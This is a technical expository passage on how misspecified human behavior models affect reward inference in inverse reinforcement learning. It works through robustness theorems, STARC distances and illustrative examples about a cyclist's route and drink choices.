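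When ε is above 0, a wrong model can have a smaller worst-case error than the right one. To take an example that is not from Skalse and Abate's work, suppose g gives the same policy for R₁, R₂ and R₃, where R₃ lies between the other two, at distance ε from each. A learner with the correct model g might infer R₁ when the truth is R₂, an error of nearly 2ε. A learner whose model links that policy only to R₃ is never off by more than ε. Skalse and Abate show that this advantage is limited, because if any model is ε-robust to g, then two rewards for which g gives the same policy are at most 2ε apart.

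### How far the reward may shift

For the STARC distance and any ε below 0.5, Skalse and Abate also describe every allowed t. It can apply any amount of potential shaping, next-state redistribution and positive scaling, since these leave the policy ordering unchanged. In between, it can shift the reward by a Euclidean length of at most

‖c(R)‖ × sin(2 arcsin ε),

where R is the reward just before the shift, c(R) is the smallest reward that differs from R by shaping and redistribution, and ‖c(R)‖ is its length. For the cyclist's true reward this length is 5.58.

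The formula comes from a right-angled triangle. If c(R) is an arrow from the origin, the shift can move its tip anywhere within a ball centred on the tip. The arrow turns furthest when the shifted arrow is tangent to the ball. The shifted arrow then meets the ball's radius at a right angle, so the radius is ‖c(R)‖ sin θ, where θ is the angle between the two arrows. The STARC distance is sin(θ/2), so it stays within ε when θ is at most 2 arcsin ε. The factor sin(2 arcsin ε) equals 2ε√(1 − ε²), which is close to 2ε when ε is small. At ε = 0.1, the reward can shift by up to 19.9% of the length of c(R).

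The conference version of the theorem has sin(2 arcsin(ε/2)) instead, which is only about half as large. That would be correct if STARC distances were not halved at the end, but the same paper defines them with the halving. The journal-length version, also from 2024, has the correct constant. The conference version's condition is safe but stricter than necessary. At ε = 0.1 it would rule out a shift of 15%, although such a shift can produce a distance of at most 0.075.

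The cyclist who follows the entropy model fits the corrected formula. To a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality, she seems to get 0.62 from riding to the park. Shaping and scaling account for part of the change in her apparent reward, and the remaining shift has length 0.35, or 6.2% of 5.58. This matches the STARC distance of 0.031 found earlier. The theorem requires every candidate reward to pass this test, so one that passes is not enough.

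### Why a fixed bias fails

The permitted shift is proportional to the size of the reward, which rules out many ordinary biases. The cyclist's morning drink gives an example, again with numbers invented and calculated for illustration. She values tea at 3, coffee at 2 and juice at 1, or (1, 0, −1) after subtracting the mean. The juice stands at the front of the fridge, and she chooses as if it were worth 0.5 more than it is. The table shows what a learner that ignores this habit would infer for true rewards of different strengths.

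| True reward (tea, coffee, juice) | Inferred reward | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, −10 | 10, 0, −9.5 | 0.007 |
| 1, 0, −1 | 1, 0, −0.5 | 0.095 |
| 0.1, 0, −0.1 | 0.1, 0, 0.4 | 0.93 |
| 0, 0, −0.25 | 0, 0, 0.25 | 1 |

The habit has little effect when she cares a lot about her drink, but it overwhelms a weak preference. The example in the last row generalizes to any fixed bias b that affects the policy ordering. A person whose true reward is −b/2 acts as if it were b/2, which ranks all policies in the opposite order. So if the candidate set includes such weak rewards, no guarantee with ε below 1 is possible. If she had no preference at all, c(R) would have length 0, and even the slightest habit would look like a preference.

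Excluding weak rewards restores a guarantee. After subtracting the mean, the juice bias has length 0.41. If every candidate reward has length at least 1.41 after the same step, the bias can rotate it by at most 17 degrees, and the distance stays below 0.15. This helps only if people's real preferences are that strong.

A similar problem arises when a learner assumes Boltzmann rationality and the person follows the entropy model. Suppose the park had a third path, giving it three options to the bridge's two. With α = 1, a cyclist who cared about none of the routes would ride toward the park as if it were worth 0.9 × log(3/2) = 0.36 more than the bridge. This difference does not shrink as her preferences get weaker, so in that environment the Boltzmann model has no guarantee for the entropy model at any ε below 1, unless the candidate set excludes weak rewards.

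### A wrong inverse temperature

One mistake does no harm at all to the ranking. Suppose the learner assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, while the person's β is really 3. Multiplying a reward by 3 multiplies every Q⋆ by 3, so

exp(3 × Q⋆ under R) = exp(1 × Q⋆ under 3R).

A person with β = 3 and the reward R behaves exactly like someone with β = 1 and the reward 3R. Here t(R) = 3R, which ranks all policies in the same order as R, so the STARC distance between the two rewards is 0. Errors in the entropy weight α are also harmless, because doubling α has the same effect on behavior as halving the reward.

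Skalse and Abate first proved this in 2023, along with a converse. If the inferred reward has to rank every policy correctly, the Boltzmann model is robust only to a wrong β, and the entropy model only to a wrong α. The true β can depend on the reward in any way. For instance, people with strong preferences might choose more carefully.

There is reason to expect this kind of tolerance in other models. Suppose a model is continuous, meaning that small changes to the reward cause only small changes to the policy, and that it ignores the reward's scale. It gives R the same policy as R/1000, R/1,000,000 and so on, and by continuity the same policy as a reward of 0. This is true of every R, so the person's preferences make no difference to her behavior. Any useful continuous model must therefore respond to scale for at least some rewards. But scale doesn't affect how a reward ranks policies, so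 a learner can infer the wrong scale and still rank policies correctly.

The error matters if someone uses the inferred reward for more than ranking one person's options. Suppose two people have the same true reward, but one has β = 1 and the other has β = 3. A planner who added up their inferred rewards would give the second person three times as much weight only because she chooses more consistently.

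### An inverse temperature that varies

The guarantee requires β to stay constant throughout the data. Suppose the cyclist is sleepy on half of her mornings and picks a drink at random (β = 0), but chooses carefully on the rest (β = 3). Her preference never changes. The learner fits one reward to all the mornings with β = 1. In each row of this table, β averages 1.5 over the two halves of the data.

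| β in each half of the data | Share of tea, coffee, juice | Inferred reward | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 78.6%, 17.5%, 3.9% | 1.50, 0, −1.50 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 76.6%, 18.1%, 5.3% | 1.37, −0.07, −1.30 | 0.023 |
| 0 and 3 | 64.2%, 19.0%, 16.8% | 0.85, −0.36, −0.49 | 0.22 |

The inferred rewards are the logarithms of the shares, minus their mean. When β is constant, these logarithms are evenly spaced, like her true rewards. Pooling makes the spacing uneven because it averages the shares rather than their logarithms. On careful mornings she picks coffee 20 times as often as juice, but both are rare (4.7% and 0.2%). The random mornings add 16.7 percentage points to each pooled share, which makes coffee and juice look almost equally good. If she never made a mistake on careful mornings, they would look equally good, and the distance would be 0.26.

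The learner still ranks the drinks correctly, so a machine that served the best one would serve tea. The error appears when the machine has to compare gambles. Under the inferred reward, a gamble with a 10% chance of tea and a 90% chance of juice is worth −0.35, slightly better than a certain coffee at −0.36. Under her true reward, the gamble is worth −0.8 and coffee is worth 0. Choosing the gamble therefore loses 40% of the range between her best and worst drinks.

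Another theorem by Skalse and Abate explains why tea still ranks first. Suppose the inferred reward only needs to have the same optimal policies as the true one, even if it ranks the other policies wrongly. The Boltzmann model then tolerates any g that gives every action a nonzero probability and makes the optimal actions, and no others, the most likely in each state. A mixture of Boltzmann policies with different values of β has this property, unless she always chooses completely at random. So when β varies, the inferred reward still has the right optimal policies, even in problems with many states. The entropy model lacks this property because it can make a worse action more likely than a better one, as it did when the cyclist went to the park on 54% of mornings.

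### Why the optimality model tolerates nothing

The optimality model fails because it gives the same policy for some rewards that order policies differently. In a finite environment, each state has finitely many possible sets of optimal actions, so the model can produce only finitely many policies. But there are infinitely many policy orderings, except when there is one state with two actions. If two rewards with different orderings give the same policy and are a distance E apart, the model fails condition 2 for every ε below E.

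In the drinks example, E is large. If the cyclist always orders tea, her reward could be almost (1, 1, −2), with coffee nearly as good as tea, or almost (1, −2, 1), with juice nearly as good. These two directions are 120 degrees apart, which is a STARC distance of 0.87. So with three drinks, the optimality model is not ε-robust to anything for any ε below 0.87. The case of two drinks is an exception because knowing which one she prefers settles the whole ordering.

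Asking only for the right optimal policies doesn't create room for error. Even if the learner observes every optimal action in each state, those actions determine only the set of optimal policies. A change to the reward that preserves this set doesn't change the predicted behavior, so composing the model with such a change gives back the same model. The Boltzmann model has some room for error because its policies also depend on details that don't affect the ranking, such as the scale of the reward.

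### A 2026 guarantee for mistaken experts

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, November 2026) makes the same kind of assumption. It studies a learner that chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task. The expert follows the entropy model, and the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If the learner has the right model, its worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of rounds of demonstrations.

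In an appendix, Villin and colleagues allow the expert to be slightly wrong about the task. The expert acts on weights θ̃ instead of the true weights θ, and must use the same θ̃ in every environment. In the terms used above, t turns θ into θ̃. Up to constant factors, the learner's loss is at most the usual estimation error plus ε_mis, the expert's largest loss in any of the environments from acting on θ̃. Villin and colleagues note that more demonstrations cannot remove this second term.

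Villin and colleagues apply this to an expert with the wrong inverse temperature. The learner infers a reward with the right ranking but the wrong scale, so the policy it trains is too decisive or too random. The upper bound on the resulting loss grows with the square of the relative error in the inverse temperature. This loss is consistent with the STARC distance of 0 because they count the entropy bonus as part of what the expert wants.

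In the drinks example, this loss can be small. Suppose the learner assumes an inverse temperature of 1. For a single choice, the loss equals the KL divergence of the trained policy from the ideal one, which measures how badly the ideal policy predicts choices drawn from the trained policy. If the true inverse temperature is 1.1, the loss is 0.0020, and if it is 1.2, the loss is 0.0076. Doubling the error makes the loss nearly four times as large. A machine that always served the top-ranked drink would be unaffected by the error.

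Villin and colleagues also measure loss in absolute terms, while STARC bounds it as a share of what the person could have gained or lost. If a person has weak preferences, a fixed bias can lead the learner to get them backwards. Her loss is then small in absolute terms but can be large as a share.

However, the guarantee covers only small errors. In the directions that the demonstrations can reveal, the distance between θ̃ and θ must be at most 1/(ηBH(H + 1)), where η is the assumed inverse temperature, B is a bound on the length of the feature vectors, and H is the number of steps in the task. With η = B = 1 and ten steps, the limit is 1/110, or about 0.009. If θ has length 1 and the demonstrations can reveal all of it, the assumed inverse temperature has to be within 1% of the true one for the guarantee to apply.

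### A perfect fit does not show that the reward is right

When the reward can be any function of state and action, the standard noisy models fit the data well even when they are wrong. With the log-probability reward described earlier, the entropy model fits any policy that gives every action some chance. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that if the person does not follow that model, the inferred reward still exists, but it need not be the one she has.

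The Boltzmann model is equally flexible. Skalse and Abate observe that any policy that gives every action some chance has the Boltzmann form for some set of action values, and that some reward produces any given set of action values. This is useful because the learner can explain every such policy, but it also means that the quality of the fit doesn't show whether the model is right.

The half-asleep cyclist is an example. The inferred reward (0.85, −0.36, −0.49) exactly reproduces the frequencies of her choices, 64.2%, 19.0% and 16.8%. It would also predict next month's frequencies correctly if she were half asleep equally often, so a test on held-out data would not reveal the problem. Sorting the mornings by how long she had slept might reveal it, because she would choose tea 95% of the time in one group and 33% in the other.

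The 2025 paper also shows how to select a single reward from all those that fit, for example by setting the reward for doing nothing to 0 in every state, as economists often do. In a fixed environment, all the rewards that fit rank the policies in the same way, so if misspecification makes that ranking wrong, selecting a single reward does not correct it.

A learner can get some evidence that its assumptions are wrong by restricting the rewards it can infer. If the reward must be a weighted sum of a few features, there are policies that no choice of weights can explain, so a poor fit shows that something is wrong. Villin and colleagues require one reward to explain behavior in several environments, which data can also contradict. But neither test detects a person who consistently acts on θ̃ instead of θ, because she behaves exactly as the model predicts for someone who really wants θ̃.

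## A person whose behavior differs slightly in an arbitrary way

We often don't know which bias makes a learner's model wrong. We may know only that, whatever the cyclist wants, the model predicts the probability of each of her choices to within a few percentage points. This doesn't mean that she acts on a slightly different reward in the sense of the theorem above. In 2024 Skalse and Abate proved that, for any continuous behavioral model, including Boltzmann rationality and maximal causal entropy, the inferred reward can rank policies in the opposite order to the true reward even when the errors in predicted behavior are small.

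### When small changes in behavior are harmless

A distance between policies, such as the Euclidean distance between their lists of probabilities, makes "slightly" exact. A model g is a *δ-perturbation* of f if g differs from f and g(R) is within δ of f(R) for every candidate reward R. The assumed model f is *ε-robust to δ-perturbation* if it is ε-robust to misspecification with every δ-perturbation g that produces only policies f can also produce. This definition covers every bias whose effect on behavior is always small. It also covers sampling error, because a learner that sees a limited number of choices has to estimate the policy and will get it slightly wrong.

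Skalse and Abate proved that f has this robustness exactly when it is *ε/δ-separating*, meaning that whenever two rewards satisfy d(R₁, R₂) > ε, the distance between the policies f(R₁) and f(R₂) is greater than δ.

Separation is enough to guarantee that the inferred reward is within ε of the true reward. Suppose the true reward is R⋆ and the learner infers R̂, so that f(R̂) = g(R⋆). Since g is a δ-perturbation of f, the policy g(R⋆) is within δ of f(R⋆), and therefore so is f(R̂). If R̂ and R⋆ were more than ε apart, f(R̂) and f(R⋆) would be more than δ apart by separation, contradicting the previous step.

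For the converse, suppose that R₁ and R₂ are more than ε apart but f gives them policies within δ of each other. Let g equal f, except that it swaps these two policies. Then g is a δ-perturbation of f, and a learner that assumes f will infer R₂ from a person whose reward is R₁. If f gives both rewards the same policy, the swap changes nothing, but then f fails condition 2 of the definition of robustness.

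A person who differs from the model only by swapping two policies would be very strange, but ordinary habits can cause similar errors in the inferred reward. For example, the cyclist's habit of favoring the juice at the front of the fridge also made a weak preference look like its opposite.

### Why no continuous model separates rewards

Suppose a café sells only tea and coffee, and the learner assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1. (The drinks examples and calculations in this part do not come from the works cited.) If the cyclist values tea at 0.1 more than coffee, the model predicts that she buys tea on 1/(1 + e^−0.1) = 52.5% of mornings. If she values coffee at 0.1 more than tea, it predicts 47.5%. These predictions differ by only 5 percentage points, but the rewards rank the drinks in opposite orders, so their STARC distance is 1. If the cyclist slightly prefers tea but habit shifts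 5 percentage points of her choices to coffee, her choices will match the model's prediction for someone who prefers coffee.

A smaller difference in value brings the two policies closer together. When the difference is 0.01, the policies are half a percentage point apart, but the STARC distance between the rewards is still 1. In any environment, a reward that ranks some policies above others can be scaled down until it is close to its own negative. A continuous model then gives the two rewards similar policies, even though they rank policies in opposite orders. So no continuous model is ε/δ-separating for any ε below 1 and any δ above 0. The optimality model is not continuous, because a tiny change in reward can change the best action, but it also fails for small ε, as shown earlier.

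The theorem holds for any policy distance that is small whenever the Euclidean distance is small. Skalse and Abate note in the journal-length version of their work that a similar result holds for every sound and complete reward distance, not just STARC. In that result, the smallest distance between two opposite rewards replaces the limit of 1 on ε.

Sampling error and bias can both cause a reversal, but more data reduces only sampling error. A cyclist who buys tea with probability 52.5% has about a 27% chance of buying more coffee than tea over 100 mornings, and about a 5% chance over 1,000. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* bounds the effect of errors in the estimated policy, but only under the assumption that the entropy model is right.

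### Why fixing the size of the reward does not help

Requiring all candidate rewards to have the same Euclidean length, or at least some minimum length, does not rule out the weak preferences that cause the trouble. Skalse and Abate show that the theorem still holds if the candidate set contains every reward of some fixed length c, because most of that length can come from potential shaping, which doesn't affect any choice.

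In the café, shaping adds the same constant to both drinks. A reward of 7.12 for tea and 7.02 for coffee has length 10, and so does a reward of 7.02 for tea and 7.12 for coffee. Both rewards are large, but the drinks still differ by only 0.1, so the model predicts the same 52.5% and 47.5% as before. In larger environments, the proof starts with a small reward and its negative, both at right angles to every reward that gives all policies the same return. It then adds the same large shaping term to both. By Pythagoras, the two sums have equal lengths, and they still rank all policies in opposite orders.

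The relevant size is therefore ‖c(R)‖, the length of R after removing shaping and redistribution. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the counterexample lies close to the zero reward and that suitable assumptions could rule it out. They say that assumptions about the true reward would leave all their other negative results largely unchanged.

### A bias that targets the data

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) constructs an example in which a small error in the model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred reward, however strong the person's preferences are. In the paper's setting, the reward has parameters θ, and the learner chooses the θ that makes a finite set of observed actions most likely under its model. The error in the reward is the squared Euclidean distance between the true and inferred parameters. The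 error in the model is the largest KL divergence, over all states and θ, between the person's policy and the assumed one.

Their theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. It starts from any dataset, any assumed model and any tolerance, however small. There is then a person whose policy differs from the model by less than the tolerance, but whose true parameters are far from the inferred ones. The theorem also excludes simple bad luck, because every action in the dataset is the person's most likely action in that state. The construction has three steps:

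1. Work out which parameters the learner will infer from the dataset, and choose true parameters θ⋆ far away from them.
2. For a person with reward θ⋆, raise the probability density to a very high level in a narrow window around each observed action. Apart from the rescaling that keeps the total probability at 1, leave the policy as the model predicts it, and leave the policies for all other rewards unchanged.
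3. Narrow the windows until the KL divergence is below the tolerance.

The last step always succeeds because the density in the windows has a fixed height, while the width of the windows can shrink toward zero. The learner's model omits the windows, so it infers the same parameters as before. A learner with the correct model would infer θ⋆, because θ⋆ makes the observed actions more likely than any other reward does.

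The theorem puts the squared error above half of the largest possible squared distance between parameters, but this constant is too high. If θ can be any number from 0 to 1 and the learner infers 0.5, no true value gives a squared error above 0.25. By the triangle inequality, some parameters always lie at least half the largest distance away from the inferred ones, so the construction can still produce a large squared error, about a quarter of the largest squared distance.

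Hong and colleagues illustrate the construction with a person who picks a number a between 0 and 1 and gets a reward of a^θ(1 − a)^(1 − θ). Someone with θ near 0 likes small numbers, and someone with θ near 1 likes large ones. If the learner sees a single choice close to 1, it infers that θ is near 1. But the person might have θ near 0 and be a billion times as likely as the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval around that choice.

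They give two reasons to think this is unlikely in practice. First, the bias is adversarial, since it affects exactly the actions that happen to be in the dataset. Second, the dataset may not be representative of what the person does, because even actions very similar to the observed ones are unlikely. A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that for the KL divergence in the example to be 0.01, the person must pick from the boosted interval only about once in 2,000 choices. The person therefore almost never picks a number near the observed one, even though no other number has a higher probability density.

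The construction also needs continuous actions. If there are only three drinks, she chooses her most likely one with a probability of at least a third. With a KL divergence of 0.01, her probability for any drink can differ from the model's by at most about 7 percentage points, so the model must give that drink at least 26%. A bias this small therefore cannot make her favorite a drink that has a very low probability under the model.

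Hong and colleagues cite a similar pair of results from research on Bayesian inference. Owhadi and colleagues (2015) found that two similar models can lead to opposite conclusions, while Sprungk (2020) found that inference is stable when the distance between models is measured differently. The construction by Hong and colleagues breaks the assumption behind their main positive result, a bound on the reward error that is proportional to the model's error.

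### Requiring a minimum strength of preference

The theorem about continuous models depends on rewards whose choice-relevant part is nearly zero. If ‖c(R)‖ always lies between a positive minimum and a finite maximum, and the environment is finite, a continuous model is robust again provided that, like the Boltzmann and entropy models, it gives two rewards the same policy exactly when they differ by shaping and redistribution. The argument for this is not from the works cited.

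We can replace every candidate reward R with c(R), which gives the same policy. The pairs of these rewards that are within the two limits on length and have a STARC distance of at least ε form a closed and bounded set. The distance between the two predicted policies varies continuously over this set, so that distance has a smallest value. The smallest value cannot be 0, because rewards with the same policy are at STARC distance 0. The model is therefore ε/δ-separating for any δ below that value, which makes it ε-robust to δ-perturbation.

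The definition of robustness does not cover behavior that no candidate reward would produce. For such behavior, a learner can choose the candidate whose predicted policy is closest to the person's policy. Suppose the person's policy is within δ/2 of the prediction for the true reward. The prediction for the inferred reward is at least as close to the person's policy, so the two predictions are within δ of each other. The inferred reward is then within ε of the true one.

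In the café, suppose one drink is always worth at least 1 more than the other. With β = 1, this difference is the log-odds of the choice, and the model predicts that she buys her favorite on at least 73.1% of mornings. A bias that shifts her choices by less than 23 percentage points cannot reverse the inferred preference.

The upper limit on ‖c(R)‖ matters once there are more than two options. In the table, the cyclist prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice by equal amounts. The last two columns show how many percentage points of her choices would have to move from one drink to the next before the two looked equally good.

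| Difference in value | Predicted tea, coffee, juice | Tea to coffee | Coffee to juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36.7%, 33.2%, 30.1% | 1.7 points | 1.6 points |
| 1 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% | 21.0 points | 7.7 points |
| 3 | 95.0%, 4.7%, 0.2% | 45.2 points | 2.2 points |
| 10 | 99.995%, 0.005%, almost 0% | 50.0 points | 0.002 points |

As her preferences get stronger, the learner is less likely to mistake her favorite drink but more likely to mistake the order of the other two, because she rarely buys them. In the limit she always buys tea, and the learner faces the same ambiguity as under the optimality model. Villin and colleagues' framework excludes experts who never vary their choices, because the randomness in an expert's choices is what makes the reward identifiable.

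The minimum applies to the reward as a whole, so a person may still be indifferent between particular options. The cyclist likes the lake path and the woodland path equally, but her ‖c(R)‖ is 5.58 because she strongly wants to avoid the car lane. A small bias toward the lake path would barely change the direction of her inferred reward.

The argument has two weaknesses. It proves that some safe δ exists but not how large it is, and in a big environment it could be tiny. Also, the strength of a preference here is relative to the randomness in her choices. A cyclist with β = 1 who values tea at 0.1 more than coffee buys tea on 52.5% of mornings, and so does one with β = 0.01 who values it at 10 more. If they are served coffee instead, the first loses 0.1 a day and the second loses 10. So the reversals can happen even when a lot is at stake. To rule them out, the learner needs to know that she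 chooses fairly consistently, not just that she cares a great deal.

### Reporting a set of rewards

A learner can also report the *feasible reward set*, which contains every reward compatible with the behavior. In its strict form, the set contains only the rewards under which the observed behavior is perfectly optimal, which makes it very sensitive to small mistakes. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends an earlier error bound to tasks with several agents, and the bound shows why. Part of it is 0 as long as the estimated policy uses only actions that the expert sometimes takes. If the policy gives any probability to an action that the expert never takes, that part jumps to its full size, whether the probability is 50% or 0.001%. For example, suppose the cyclist always means to take the bridge but rides to the park once by mistake. Perfect optimality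 would then require the park to be exactly as good as the bridge, which excludes her true reward.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) allows demonstrators to make mistakes, with a declared limit on how far each one's behavior falls short of optimal under the true reward. The learner keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their limit, so it doesn't need a formula for how people make mistakes. Rewards must be nonnegative and add up to 1, because otherwise shrinking a reward would make any behavior look nearly optimal.

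In the café example, suppose the declared limit is 0.1. If the cyclist buys tea on 52.5% of mornings, the set contains every reward from tea ahead by 0.21 to coffee ahead by 0.19. If she buys tea on 47.5% of mornings, it runs from tea ahead by 0.19 to coffee ahead by 0.21. This 5-point change in behavior would reverse a single inferred reward, but it moves each end of the set by only 0.02. In both cases, the learner correctly reports that either drink could be the one she prefers.

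This caution makes the result less informative. A reward that values everything equally makes all behavior optimal, so it always belongs to the set. Even if the cyclist bought tea on 95% of mornings, the set would still include rewards that put coffee ahead by up to 0.11. To get a single answer, Kim and colleagues choose the reward in the set that puts the demonstrators furthest ahead of a poor baseline policy, such as acting at random. In the café, this choice brings back the reversal, putting tea ahead by 0.21 when she buys tea on 52.5% of mornings and coffee ahead by 0.21 when she buys tea on 47.5%. The result is therefore stable only if whoever uses it keeps the whole set, for instance by avoiding actions that are bad under any reward in it.

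More demonstrators can make the set smaller, and Kim and colleagues prove two bounds on how wrong the remaining rewards can be. They measure this error by how far truly optimal behavior falls short of the best possible under those rewards. The first bound shows that the error is small if some mixture of the demonstrators is close to optimal and their declared limits are small. The second doesn't require any demonstrator to be near-optimal, but it does require that under every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator would exceed their declared limit, so the limits have to be nearly exact. Maximum-entropy and ranking-based estimators can keep a constant error even on data for which the first bound is arbitrarily small.

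Tests of the method used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals. A demonstrator who doesn't know a portal ignores it. In one test, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on. In the other, each demonstrator knew a single, different portal. The table shows how suboptimal the truly optimal behavior is under the recovered reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

| Demonstrators | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
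|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing knowledge | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing knowledge | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

When each demonstrator knew one portal, the maximum-entropy method learned almost nothing from the extra data because it fitted a reward to the pooled behavior, most of which was wrong at any given portal. The feasible-set method also outperformed maximum entropy in a test with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and five demonstrators who each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. Its learned score ranked a fully correct response above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, against 32% for maximum entropy and 50% for a score that treats all responses alike. These demonstrators make large, systematic mistakes that differ from person to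 person, so data from the others can correct them. The experiments do not test a small bias that everyone shares, which adding demonstrators would not average out.

The method also depends on the declared limits, because a limit that is too low can exclude the true reward from the set, and one that is too high leaves a set that rules out very little. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. This is difficult when the goal is to learn what a person prefers, because checking performance requires other evidence of what she wants.

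## When the error is bounded in proportion to the model's error

In the same 2022 paper that constructs a bias aimed at the data, Hong and colleagues prove that a small error in the model of a person causes only a small error in the inferred reward, provided that the log-likelihood is sharply curved as a function of the reward parameters.

### The bound

Let θ⋆ be the person's true reward parameters, and let θ̂ be the parameters that make her observed actions most likely under the learner's model. Write K(θ) for the KL divergence between her actual policy and the policy that the model predicts for parameters θ, averaged over the states she visits. K(θ⋆) then measures how wrong the model is about her. The theorem states that, on average over datasets,

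‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖² ≤ (2/c) K(θ⋆),

where c measures the curvature of the log-likelihood.

This measure of model error is less strict than the one in the negative result, which takes the worst case over all states and rewards. It requires the model to be accurate only for her actual reward, in the states she visits. But K(θ⋆) is infinite if the model assigns zero probability to something she sometimes does, so the bound is useless for a learner that assumes she never makes mistakes.

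The earlier café example illustrates the bound. (The café calculations in this part do not come from the works cited.) The cyclist values tea 0.1 more than coffee, but out of habit she chooses as if coffee were worth 0.2 more than it is, so she picks tea 47.5% of the time instead of the predicted 52.5%. K(θ⋆) is therefore 0.0050. The learner infers that coffee is worth 0.1 more than tea, so the squared error in the difference is 0.04. If the learner knows that the drinks differ in value by at most 1, c is 0.197 and the bound on the squared error is 0.051.

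For small errors, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift in her choices. Halving the shift would divide K(θ⋆) by four and halve the bound on the error itself.

The learner still gets her preference backwards, because the bound limits only how far the parameters move, and a small move is enough to reverse a weak preference.

### What strong concavity requires

Let ℓ(θ) be the average log-probability that the model with parameters θ gives to the person's actions. It is *strongly concave* with constant c > 0 if, for all θ and θ₀,

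ℓ(θ) ≤ ℓ(θ₀) + (slope at θ₀) · (θ − θ₀) − (c/2)‖θ − θ₀‖².

With one parameter, this means the second derivative is never above −c. If ℓ has a sharp peak, parameters far from it fit the data much worse. A slight error in the model can move a nearly flat peak a long way.

In the café example, the curvature is q(1 − q), where q is the predicted probability of tea, and c is the smallest value of the curvature over the allowed range.

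| Largest allowed difference in value | c | Largest possible error when K(θ⋆) = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 1.23 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 14.8 |

The guarantee gets much weaker when very strong preferences are possible, because someone who almost always buys tea reveals little about how much she prefers it.

Hong and colleagues make a stronger assumption, that strong concavity holds for every action in every state separately, in both the person's policy and the model. With one parameter, this means the probability of an action may rise and then fall as the parameter increases, but may never fall and then rise. They consider this natural because if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should not turn her toward vanilla.

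They also give a simple counterexample, on a three-by-three grid with no slipping and no discounting. From the center, going up is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ. It is the best action only when θ is below 4 or above 6. Suppose the only alternative is worth 6. (That simplification and the following numbers are not in the paper.) A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 goes up 98% of the time at θ = 0, 27% at θ = 5, and 98% at θ = 10. If a learner sees her go up 90% of the time, θ = 1.8 and θ = 8.2 explain this equally well. The learner needs other data to decide between them, and a small error in its model could make it choose the wrong one, which would move θ̂ by 6.4.

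### A short proof for unlimited data

With unlimited data, the bound has a short proof that requires only that ℓ, the average under the assumed model, be strongly concave. The paper does not include this proof.

1. Since θ̂ maximizes ℓ, the slope there is zero. (If θ̂ lies on the edge of a convex set of allowed parameters, the slope term is at most zero, which is enough.) Putting θ₀ = θ̂ and θ = θ⋆ into the definition gives (c/2)‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖² ≤ ℓ(θ̂) − ℓ(θ⋆).
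2. ℓ(θ) equals −K(θ) plus a term that depends only on the person's own policy. That term cancels, so ℓ(θ̂) − ℓ(θ⋆) = K(θ⋆) − K(θ̂).
3. Therefore ‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖² ≤ (2/c)[K(θ⋆) − K(θ̂)]. Since K(θ̂) cannot be negative, the theorem follows.

The difference in brackets is how much the learner improves its fit by moving away from the true parameters. If no change in reward could imitate a habit, this difference is zero. Suppose the learner assumes that tea, coffee and juice are worth θ, 0 and −θ, and the true θ is 1. The model predicts that the cyclist chooses them 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% of the time. Out of habit, the cyclist chooses tea and juice 4 percentage points less often each, and coffee 8 points more often. K(θ⋆) is then 0.024, and if θ can lie anywhere between −2 and 2, the original bound allows an error of 0.55. But the learner still infers exactly θ = 1, because maximum likelihood here matches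 only the gap between the shares of tea and juice, which the habit leaves unchanged. The two KL terms are therefore equal, and the sharper bound is 0.

The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the person's policy. Hong and colleagues point out that their adversarial bias violates log-concavity because it changes the probabilities of the observed actions abruptly. But if the assumed model is strongly concave, a person with this bias could mislead a learner with unlimited data only slightly, because she rarely makes the choices that the bias makes more likely.

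The published proof has a gap near the end. It subtracts the average of log[p(a | s; θ̂) / q(a | s; θ̂)], where p is the true behavioral model and q the assumed one, then drops this average because a KL divergence cannot be negative. The average would be a KL divergence if the actions came from a person with parameters θ̂, but they come from a person with parameters θ⋆. In the café example, someone with the same habit whose true preference was θ̂ would buy tea on 42.6% of mornings, and the average is −0.0050. Subtracting a negative number makes the right-hand side larger, so the proof can't drop the term. The short proof avoids this step, so the theorem still holds for unlimited data.

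For limited data, the theorem depends on the unusual assumption that θ⋆ is the best fit to the dataset itself under the true model. This assumption rules out sampling error. Without it, the bound would wrongly imply that a learner with a perfect model makes no error after a hundred mornings.

### What the experiments measured

Hong and colleagues ran five kinds of experiment, and each inferred a single reward parameter.

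| Task | Parameter inferred | How the demonstrator differs from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworlds | Reward at the goal | Underestimates the chance of slipping |
| Gridworlds | Reward at the goal | Discounts the future too heavily |
| Lunar Lander, continuous controls | Position of the landing pad | Has false beliefs about thrust |
| Lunar Lander, continuous controls | Position of the landing pad | Is still learning the task |
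| Lunar Lander, discrete controls | Position of the landing pad | Follows a policy cloned from 10 people |

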